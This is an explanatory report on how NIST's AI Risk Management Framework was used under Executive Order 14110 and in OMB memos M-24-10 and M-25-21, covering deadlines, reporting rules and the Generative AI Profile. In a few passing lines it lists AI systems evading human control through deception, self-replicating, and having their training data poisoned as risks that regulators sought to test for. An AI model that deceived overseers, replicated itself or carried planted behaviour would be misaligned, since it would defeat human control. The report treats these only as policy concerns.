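# NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Resource Center under Executive Order 14110, 2023–2024

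## What NIST had built by October 2023 and what the executive order added

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It maintains reference standards, publishes technical guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity, and works with industry on common specifications. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI product or fine the company that sells it. Its guidance is binding only when someone with legal authority, such as Congress, a regulator or the White House, requires people to follow it.

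On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST a list of AI tasks with deadlines and told other parts of the government to draw on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST had already published. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management policy to federal agencies, set binding rules for agencies' own use of AI that drew on the same framework. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

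### The framework and its website

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023 as NIST AI 100-1. The framework is voluntary, as Congress had called for in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST (2025) describes the drafting as open and consensus-driven, with a request for information, several public drafts and multiple workshops. The framework is for organizations of all sizes and in all sectors, which gives a practical reason, besides the statute, for keeping it voluntary. It would work poorly as a set of binding rules because it cannot fix in advance how much error a hospital, a bank or a two-person software firm should tolerate.

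The AI RMF divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, an employer might want software that ranks job applications. Under Govern, the employer decides who is responsible for the software and who may switch it off. Under Map, it works out what the software is for, whose applications it will rank and how it could hurt them, for instance by marking down people with gaps in their work history. Under Measure, it tests how often the software rejects applicants whom an experienced recruiter would have interviewed, and whether that rate differs between men and women. Under Manage, it acts on the results, perhaps by correcting the software or dropping it. Govern applies throughout the other three functions, since somebody has to be responsible for each of them. The framework is voluntary, and employers that use it choose their own acceptable error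 rate.

Guidance this general needs supporting material, which NIST put online in the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC). NIST opened the website on March 30, 2023, and the government announced it during that week's White House Summit for Democracy. In its launch notice, NIST listed the AI RMF and the first complete version of its companion Playbook, which suggests ways to put the framework into practice. Readers could filter the Playbook by function, topic and their own role in building or using AI. NIST also released a glossary as a beta spreadsheet and promised a final version after community comments. It used crosswalks, documents that match parts of the AI RMF to other frameworks and international standards, so that organizations already following one of those could see how much of the work they had done.

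Sources differ on how complete the site was at launch. The launch notice lists a tracker of AI standards around the world and a hub of testing metrics as already available. NIST's *About the Center* lists both among the improvements expected "in the coming months", with case studies from outside users to come later still. During 2023 the AIRC also served NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group, whose outside volunteers were studying how to apply the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. By October NIST had finished the general framework but not its application to generative AI, which Biden's order addressed first.

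### The tasks and their deadlines

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers topics including visas, patents, health care, competition and federal hiring. NIST's tasks are mostly in section 4, on safety and security. The order assigned some tasks to the Secretary of Commerce "acting through the Director of" NIST and others to the Secretary alone, with NIST doing the work. In one case, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) took the lead. Deadlines run from October 30, 2023, unless the table gives another starting point.

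| Section | Task | Deadline | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i) | Guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, and an initiative on evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines for red-teaming, and help in making test environments available | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
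| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start of work with industry on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids | 180 days | April 27, 2024 |
| 4.5(a) | Commerce report on authenticating, labeling and detecting synthetic content | 240 days | June 26, 2024 |
| 4.5(b) | Commerce guidance on the same tools and practices | 180 days after the report | December 23, 2024 at the latest |
| 9(b) | Guidelines for agencies on evaluating differential privacy | 365 days | October 29, 2024 |
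| 10.1(d)(i) | Guidelines, tools and practices to support OMB's minimum practices | 90 days after OMB's guidance of March 28, 2024 | June 26, 2024 |
| 11(b) | Commerce plan for global engagement on AI standards | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 11(c)(i) | AI in Global Development Playbook, led by State and USAID with NIST's help | 365 days | October 29, 2024 |

The Secure Software Development Framework is NIST's older guidance on writing software with fewer security holes. The nucleic acid task concerns companies that make DNA and RNA to order, and it arose from the worry that AI could make it easier for customers to misuse these products. Differential privacy is a mathematical method for releasing information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about a particular member. The guidelines are needed because an agency that buys software with such a guarantee cannot easily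 tell how good the guarantee is.

The red-teaming task had the widest reach. The order defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by people acting as attackers. NIST was to write procedures for developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models. These models are trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards. The task excluded AI that is part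 of a national security system.

The order's first deadlines were tight, but its later steps stretched over a long period. The clearest example is the work on synthetic content. After Commerce's report and its guidance, OMB had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish. The council that writes federal purchasing rules was then to consider amending those rules. If each step had taken the full time allowed, OMB's would have come in June 2025, five months into the next presidential term.

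### How the order sent the framework to other bodies

Besides assigning new tasks, Biden directed other agencies to use the existing AI RMF. The firmest instruction went to OMB. Under section 10.1(b)(iv), its guidance on federal use of AI had to specify minimum risk-management practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. The order named six practices, derived from the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House document: consulting the public, assessing data quality, assessing and reducing discriminatory effects, giving notice that AI is in use, monitoring systems after deployment, and granting human consideration and a remedy to people who receive an adverse decision. OMB made its minimum practices compulsory for agencies in memorandum M-24-10, issued on March 28, 2024, the last day the order allowed. Section 10.1(d)(i) required NIST to give agencies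 tools for carrying out those practices.

The order's instructions for work abroad were looser and did not bind foreign governments or standards bodies. The Secretary of Commerce had to ensure that the principles of the AI RMF and of the government's standards strategy for emerging technology guided American work on international AI standards. The State Department and USAID had to adapt the framework's principles and practices to conditions outside the United States in their development playbook.

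The AI RMF came closest to binding private companies in critical infrastructure, which includes power, water and food supply. Section 4.3(a)(iii) of the order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the framework, "as appropriate", into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Section 4.3(a)(iv) gave the president's national security adviser and the director of OMB 240 days from the completion of those guidelines to coordinate the agencies with authority over infrastructure. Those agencies were to "develop and take steps" toward mandating the guidelines or suitable parts of them. The order could only encourage independent regulators to consider doing the same. If the agencies had mandated the guidelines, parts of a voluntary NIST framework would have become law for utilities, though NIST itself would have gained no power over them.

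The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first step by issuing guidelines on April 26, 2024, one day before the deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the drafting, according to the DHS release that Publicnow (2024) carried on April 29. The guidelines cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. To address these risks, DHS adopted all four of NIST's functions, as Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reported. The summary in ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) shows that the AI RMF needed little adaptation. Under Measure, for example, DHS advised operators to identify repeatable methods and metrics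 for monitoring AI risks.

The 240 days for the second step, counted from April 26, ended on December 22, 2024, four weeks before the order was revoked. DHS meanwhile published another framework for AI in critical infrastructure, which was still voluntary. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as assigning responsibilities to five groups, including cloud providers, AI developers, and infrastructure owners and operators. The revocation removed the order as a basis for any work toward a mandate.

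A mandate would also have been based on limited knowledge of the risks. A neighboring provision of the order gave the agencies that oversee each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess the risks AI posed to it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked all 17 resulting assessments against six basic activities. Every assessment identified uses of AI in the sector, and 16 fully identified ways of reducing risk. But only one estimated how likely any harm was, and none combined likelihood and severity into a level of risk, so no agency could fully match its remedies to its risks. In the AI RMF's terms, the agencies had done a fair amount of the Map function and very little of the Measure function. They told GAO that 90 days was short, and GAO also blamed incomplete instructions from DHS. The department issued a better template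 in August 2024 for the next round of assessments, due in January 2025.

### The reporting duty on AI developers

The order contained one direct link between the voluntary guidance NIST would write and a legal duty on AI companies. Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected their model weights, the learned parameters needed to run a model. Under item (i)(C) they also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST".

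Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had already run on four dangers: making biological weapons easier to obtain or use, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, unless Commerce set other conditions.

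The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, sent a one-time mandatory survey to selected companies on January 26, 2024. A proposed rule published on September 11 would require regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would send follow-up questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies crossed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total.

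In its proposed rule, BIS asked for results from "relevant AI red-team testing" but left out the order's reference to NIST guidance, both in the rule's text and in its summary of the order's requirements. BIS kept the list of topics open, so it could still have asked companies whether they had followed NIST's methods. But a company reading only the rule would not have learned that those methods mattered.

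Critics challenged the legal basis of the order and the rule. Both relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for the national defense. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected that this was an emergency statute with no place in peacetime oversight of software. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, conceded that the use was new, since earlier administrations had mostly run single surveys of defense-related industries. But he thought the legal objection was weak, because nothing in the act rules out continuous reporting and Congress has widened its definition of national defense to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. He also noted that the companies best placed to sue had not opposed the reporting requirement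 in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could collect and do with the information.

Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration changed course, which it did. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalized, based on a copy from November 15, 2024. Neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal appears to have followed.

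### Money, enforcement and revocation

Two clauses at the end of the order limited its force. One made the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the order gave NIST a long list of tasks but no money for them. The other prevented the order from creating any right enforceable in court against the government, so neither a civil rights group nor an AI company could sue under the order if NIST missed a deadline or wrote guidance it considered worthless. The pressure on NIST came from the White House and depended on its continued interest in the work.

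Executive Order 14110 lasted a little under 15 months before Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. Section 5(a) required the president's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto to "immediately review" all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The review covered everything NIST had produced under Biden's order. The AI RMF was safer because NIST had published it nine months before Biden signed the order, under an act of Congress that the revocation did not affect.

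## How OMB memo M-24-10 used the framework in rules for federal agencies

The order directed OMB to derive its minimum practices from the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint is a white paper from October 2022 with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to AI. M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made neither document binding. It required agencies to follow OMB's own list of minimum practices and "encouraged" them to add practices from other sources, such as the AI RMF and the Blueprint, where appropriate.

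OMB had settled on this approach by November 2023, when its draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), included almost the same sentence of encouragement. A few commenters asked OMB to incorporate the AI RMF into the final version. OMB's published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), simply referred them to that sentence. M-24-10's other references to NIST are minor. A footnote cites NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a recommendation on buying generative AI suggests putting relevant NIST standards into contracts.

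OMB probably made a separate list because the AI RMF is too general to enforce. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describe OMB's AI memos as "intermediate instruments", which must be specific enough for OMB to check compliance but general enough to cover uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. They also argue that OMB took substantive provisions directly from the Blueprint. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has first-hand knowledge of the history but also a stake in it. The texts at least partly support their argument, since M-24-10 requires notice, human review and checks for discrimination. The AI RMF's influence is harder to prove because OMB did not attribute any particular practice to it.

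### Which uses of AI the rules covered

Each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer to carry out M-24-10. The officer had to promote AI within the agency and manage its risks, two duties that can conflict. The largest agencies also needed a governance board chaired by the deputy secretary. All agencies had 180 days, until September 24, 2024, to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI and did not expect to. The Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) is one such plan. M-24-10 did not require the plans to refer to the AI RMF.

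Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and from 2024 they had to identify which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies were also exempt from the minimum practices. M-24-10 did not apply to AI in national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum.

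The categories depend on how an agency uses AI, so the rules can cover a product in one office but not in another. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization, and that decision significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A tool can meet these definitions even when an official signs the final decision, because the official may be relying mainly on the tool.

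In Appendix I, OMB listed uses of AI presumed to affect safety or rights, with 14 groups in each list, so that agencies would not have to argue over every case. The safety list includes controlling power grids, moving vehicles and diagnosing patients. The rights list includes forecasting crime, assessing asylum seekers, screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for benefits. A Chief AI Officer could overturn the presumption for a particular system only after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

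M-24-10 counted simple models as AI. Friedler and Selbst point out that the memo therefore covered tools such as the Department of Veterans Affairs' health risk score, which uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But it did not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so an agency could use a hand-written formula to reject the same benefit claims that a trained model would, without having to follow any of the minimum practices.

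### The minimum practices, applied to a benefits tool

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to read disability claims and recommend approving or denying them. Examiners make the final decisions but usually follow the recommendation, so the tool is rights-impacting. The table applies M-24-10's practices to this tool, in the memo's order. The first nine apply to both categories of AI, and the last six only to rights-impacting AI. The final column gives the AI RMF function that each practice most resembles. This matching is illustrative and has no official standing.

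| Practice | What the agency does with the claims tool | Closest AI RMF function |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Records the tool's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data sources | Map |
| Real-world testing | Tries the tool on realistic claims and checks its recommendations | Measure |
| Independent evaluation | Has an office that did not help build the tool review the assessment and test results | Measure |
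| Ongoing monitoring | Watches for falling accuracy, for instance after a change in medical forms | Measure |
| Periodic review | Reconsiders the risks and repeats the tests at least once a year and after major changes | Map and Measure |
| Mitigation | Corrects the tool, adds human checks or stops using it when new risks appear | Manage |
| Training | Teaches examiners to interpret recommendations and not to trust them automatically | Govern |
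| Human oversight | Decides which actions the tool may not take alone, such as denying a claim | Govern |
| Public notice | Describes the tool in plain language in the inventory and tells claimants about it | Govern |
| Equity assessment | Compares error rates across demographic groups and reduces harmful differences | Measure and Manage |
| Public consultation | Asks disabled people and the wider public about the tool and its safeguards | Map |
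| Monitoring for discrimination | Keeps checking for unequal treatment once the tool is in use | Measure and Manage |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Tells claimants when use of the tool has led to a denial and how to contact the agency | Manage |
| Human consideration and remedy | Gives claimants a way to have a person reconsider the result | Manage |
| Opt-out | Lets claimants choose a human alternative where practicable | Manage |

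Agencies often buy AI from companies that keep their code and training data private. The agency then had to get enough descriptive information from the vendor to assess the data. It could test the tool by submitting sample claims and studying the output, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results.

For several practices, M-24-10 instructed agencies to stop using AI that did not meet their requirements, whereas the AI RMF, being voluntary, could only advise organizations to stop. The agency should not use the claims tool unless its expected benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks and testing showed that it would work as intended. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions, to the extent the law allowed. The agency had to assess, test and monitor the tool, but OMB set no limit on wrongful denials,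 so the agency chose its own acceptable error rate, as an organization using the AI RMF does.

The protections for individual claimants had more exceptions. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct criminal investigations. They could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. An agency that already had an appeals process could use it for the AI tool. This made sense for benefits, where claimants often have a legal right to appeal, but the new rule might therefore add little for them.

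Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply the practices to new and existing AI or stop using it. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time. The agency had to apply by October 15, explain the delay and describe its interim safeguards. Chief AI Officers could also waive individual practices without OMB's approval if they found in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

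### What agencies reported by the deadline

In August 2024, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* set out how agencies should report their AI uses, extensions and waivers. As of December 17, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 1,757 uses of AI from 37 agencies, including 227 that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. FedScoop, a government technology news site, put the previous year's total at 710. Some of the increase may come from better counting, since earlier inventories were inconsistent and OMB had expanded the process.

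Most of the high-risk uses missed the deadline for at least one requirement. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that OMB gave extensions to 206 of the 227. Agencies often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations and to mitigate emerging risks. Martorana (2025), writing as federal chief information officer in *AI in Action*, said that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", which understates how common they were, since about nine in ten high-risk uses received one.

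She also reported that agencies had made progress, completing impact assessments for more than 80% of the high-risk uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These figures are compatible with the number of extensions because a use needed one even if it lacked only a single practice. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. All of these percentages come from agencies' own reports, and they don't measure the quality of the assessments.

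The December figures were also incomplete. A later version of the count, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies as of January 23, 2025, including 351 that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Martorana's percentages therefore covered about two-thirds of those 351 uses.

### Objections to the rules and OMB's replies

OMB received 208 submissions on its draft. Many commenters warned that the original deadline of August 1, 2024, was too early, and OMB moved it back four months. The 206 extensions suggest that these commenters were right about the workload. Companies and others also objected to documenting all the data used to train a model, which could be impractical for very large datasets and expose trade secrets. OMB replied that it needed only "sufficient descriptive information." It refused to drop questions about vendors' data altogether,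 because flawed training data affects how a system performs in use.

Other commenters thought the rules gave agencies too much freedom. Some worried that Chief AI Officers could waive safeguards too easily, and they proposed time limits, regular reviews, publication of waivers or no waivers at all. OMB responded by requiring officers to recertify each waiver every year and to publish a summary with reasons, as far as the law allowed. This made waivers easier to scrutinize, but officers still had a conflict of interest because they were also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, and nobody outside the agency had to approve a waiver.

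OMB's reply on enforcement was weaker. Commenters suggested tying agencies' budgets to compliance, which would have been a powerful sanction because OMB helps prepare the president's budget. OMB answered that it had several ways of overseeing agencies and did not consider it "necessary or appropriate" to commit to such penalties in advance, particularly since the relevant laws and orders did not specify them. M-24-10 also created no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue under it if an agency skipped the required testing, but could still use any appeal available under other laws.

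Commenters also asked OMB to ban some uses of AI, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB declined, arguing that its rules already directed agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. That argument depends on agencies judging their own systems honestly, so the limited enforcement matters more.

Procurement was another way to apply pressure, because agencies could set conditions before paying for a system. M-24-10 only made recommendations on buying AI, but OMB issued a separate memo on the subject, M-24-18, on September 24, 2024. Friedler and Selbst note that agencies now had to make sure the AI they bought complied with M-24-10's risk requirements if they used it in ways that affected rights or safety. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors could struggle to combine AI guidance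 with existing purchasing rules, especially in deciding when to carry out risk assessments.

### The replacement memo of April 2025

M-24-10 remained in effect after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 also rested on two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 added further instructions. OMB had cited both when a commenter questioned its power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. The statutes gave M-24-10 a wider reach than the order because their definition of an agency includes independent regulators. But they did not require the memo's specific list of practices, so a new administration could rewrite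 it.

OMB did so on April 3, 2025, with memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The same day, it replaced its procurement memo, M-24-18, with M-25-22. Friedler and Selbst quote a passage of M-25-22 that requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices.

 

The White House argued that the old rules had held agencies back. In a White House (2025) release, Greg Barbaccia of OMB blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in AI adoption. The uses reported in agency inventories more than doubled in 2024, but this doesn't show whether the rules slowed adoption, because the minimum practices became compulsory only in December of that year, too late to have had much effect on the count.

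M-25-21 kept most of M-24-10's provisions, including Chief AI Officers, governance boards, compliance plans, inventories, waivers and the duty to stop using AI that does not comply. OMB merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the principal-basis test. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) lists seven minimum practices: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. Independent review remains, as part of the impact assessment.

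Most of the cuts were to protections for people affected by AI decisions. M-25-21 does not separately require agencies to offer an opt-out, notify people of adverse decisions or assess equity. In the earlier example, the agency would still have to test its claims tool, plan for unlawful discrimination and offer an appeal where appropriate. But these rules would no longer require it to tell claimants that AI had contributed to a denial, and people who do not know that are less likely to challenge the tool. Friedler and Selbst also found that OMB had removed election infrastructure and many educational uses from the list of AI uses presumed to be high-risk.

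Agencies gained more discretion as well. Small, temporary pilot programs became exempt if the Chief AI Officer certified them. Other officials could now decide that a listed use was not high-impact if they notified the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB would see these decisions only on request. Agencies also got a new deadline of 365 days, or April 3, 2026. It replaced the old deadline before OMB's longest possible extensions would have expired in December 2025.

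Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the differences. Their view is fair for the administrative structure but less so for individuals' rights. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the new memo kept the core requirements "on paper" but that it was unclear how faithfully agencies would follow them.

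The main text of M-25-21 does not mention NIST. OMB kept the passage encouraging agencies to develop their own risk practices but removed the suggestion to draw on the AI RMF. M-24-10 had only encouraged agencies to use the framework, so the deletion removed no requirement, and agencies could still use it.

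## The guidance and test programs NIST produced in 2024

NIST finished most of the documents due on its main deadline, July 26, 2024, but was less punctual with work due on other dates. Most of the dates below come from NIST's web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which listed the agency's tasks and releases, and its October 9 status sheet, *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024).

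| Section and task | Product | Draft | Final version or launch | Deadline met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i), generative AI companion | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | April 29, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | Yes |
| 4.1(a)(i), secure software companion | SP 800-218A | April 29, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | Yes |
| 4.1(a)(i), evaluation initiative | NIST GenAI and ARIA | None | April 29 and May 28, 2024 | Yes, for the launch |
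| 4.1(a)(ii), red-teaming guidelines | Misuse-risk guidance (AI 800-1) | July 26, 2024 | None by the deadline | Draft only |
| 4.1(a)(ii), test environments | Dioptra | None | July 26, 2024 | Yes |
| 4.4(b)(ii), nucleic acid screening | Agreement with a nonprofit research consortium | None | February 16, 2024 | Yes |
| 4.5(a), synthetic content report | Memo to the White House, then AI 100-4 | April 29, 2024 | November 20, 2024 (AI 100-4) | Memo unclear; AI 100-4 almost five months late |
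| 4.5(b), synthetic content guidance | No separate document apparent | None | None | Unclear |
| 9(b), differential privacy | SP 800-226 | December 11, 2023 | March 6, 2025 | No |
| 10.1(d)(i), support for the minimum practices | No distinct product apparent | None | None | Apparently not |
| 11(b), global standards plan | AI 100-5 | April 29, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | Yes |
| 11(c)(i), development playbook | AI in Global Development Playbook, by State and USAID | None | September 2024 | Yes |

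NIST left version 1.0 of the framework unchanged and wrote the four drafts of April 29 to go with it, although National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) treated them as an update of the framework itself. NIST finalized three of the four on July 26.

For the fourth, on synthetic content, NIST wrote a memo for the Secretary of Commerce to send to the White House, and in October it was still finishing the detailed report. NIST called the report, released in November, its "first synthetic content guidance report", so it may have also counted it toward the guidance due in December.

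### How NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, applies the AI RMF to generative AI. NIST's review board approved the profile on July 25, a day before the deadline. The profile drew on several requests for information and on the Generative AI Public Working Group, whose volunteers met in a virtual workspace.

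The working group had a large influence on the contents. It covered only four topics: governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how people or software changed it). NIST acknowledges that its suggested actions mostly address those topics. The April draft had more than 400 actions, which NIST cut to 212 after the comment period.

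The Profile describes 12 risks. NIST suggests sorting them into three groups, adapted in part from a British-led international report on AI safety. Five can come from the model or its parts: confabulation (confident false output), dangerous or hateful content, loss of privacy, harmful bias and homogenization, and improperly vetted third-party components. Another five concern misuse or poor use by people: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; false or misleading information; abusive sexual imagery; and unhealthy relationships between people and AI, such as excessive trust. The remaining two are environmental damage and infringement of intellectual property. NIST puts privacy in all three groups.

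NIST limited the list to risks for which it found evidence, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. The list includes two of the order's three examples of dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, but omits the third, evading human control.

The AI RMF divides its four functions into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome. NIST attached the actions to 49 of them. For example, MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5, the outcome that a system is valid and reliable. NIST lists the risks that each action addresses and the kinds of work that each group of actions involves, such as development, deployment or procurement. An organization already using the AI RMF can therefore add the actions to its existing process instead of starting a second one.

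About 70 of the 212 actions are tagged for information integrity, which includes misinformation and provenance, while only four are tagged for environmental impacts. The difference probably reflects the working group's four topics more than any judgment that one risk is many times worse than the other.

### Confabulation, from definition to action

NIST defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The definition also covers output that departs from the user's instructions or contradicts earlier output in the same context. NIST notes that some commenters objected that the more familiar terms, "hallucination" and "fabrication", attribute human characteristics to software.

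The Profile attributes the problem to the way language models predict the next word or word fragment from statistical patterns in their training data. The resulting text is often true, but the process doesn't guarantee it. A model may also generate false citations or plausible reasoning for a wrong answer, which makes the error harder to notice. In NIST's example, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

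A hospital considering such a summarizing tool could use these actions, all of which NIST tagged for confabulation. The last column is illustrative.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum performance thresholds for approving deployment | Decide how many false statements per 100 summaries it will accept |
| MS-2.5-001 | Avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests | Refuse to rely on the model's score in a medical licensing exam |
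| MS-2.5-003 | Verify sources and citations in the output | Check that every diagnosis in a summary appears in the record it cites |
| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate the system in real-world scenarios | Have doctors compare summaries with full records during a trial on one ward |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record errors, near misses and negative impacts | Log a false summary even if a doctor catches it in time |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or retire models that perform outside set limits | Withdraw the tool if errors exceed the accepted rate |

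These steps are sensible and run from approval to withdrawal. But NIST does not suggest an acceptable error rate, a number of records to test or a way to judge which errors matter most, so the hospital has to make these difficult decisions itself.

Searching by tag can also miss relevant actions. NIST applied the confabulation tag to 18 actions: three under Govern, ten under Measure, five under Manage and none under Map. Yet two Map actions are closely related to confabulation. MP-2.3-001 recommends comparing output with known facts, and MP-2.3-003 recommends fact-checking it. NIST tagged both only for information integrity, so a hospital searching for the confabulation tag would not find them.

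### The other guidance documents

SP 800-218A extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to AI models. Conventional secure development concentrates on code, but NIST notes in the status sheet that an attacker can also compromise a model by planting malicious examples in its training data. The document therefore adds a practice of checking the integrity of training and testing data before use. It is for companies that build models, companies that build products on them, and their customers.

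AI 100-4 surveys ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, mainly by labeling content or recording its origin, detecting AI-generated material, and preventing models from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. People can remove labels from images, and detectors can miss AI-generated material or mistake human work for AI output. In the Profile, NIST therefore advises organizations to measure both false positives and false negatives.

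AI 100-5 is a plan for American participation in international AI standards, so it is less useful to people running AI systems. It sorts possible topics for standards by urgency and by whether the underlying science is ready. Scientific readiness matters because a premature standard could keep a poor test in use for years.

SP 800-226 deals with the most mathematical of the order's subjects. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that the result depends very little on any one person. Let M be the calculation, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one person's data added or removed. M satisfies the basic form of differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S:

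Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of a differential privacy guarantee. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is almost no protection. A vendor can truthfully advertise differential privacy in both cases, so an agency has to ask for the value of ε, whether the guarantee covers everything about a person or only a single record, and who can see the raw data before noise is added. NIST's guidelines help buyers examine such claims, including what a vendor has not promised. They became final more than four months late, after Trump had revoked the order.

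### Test software and evaluation programs

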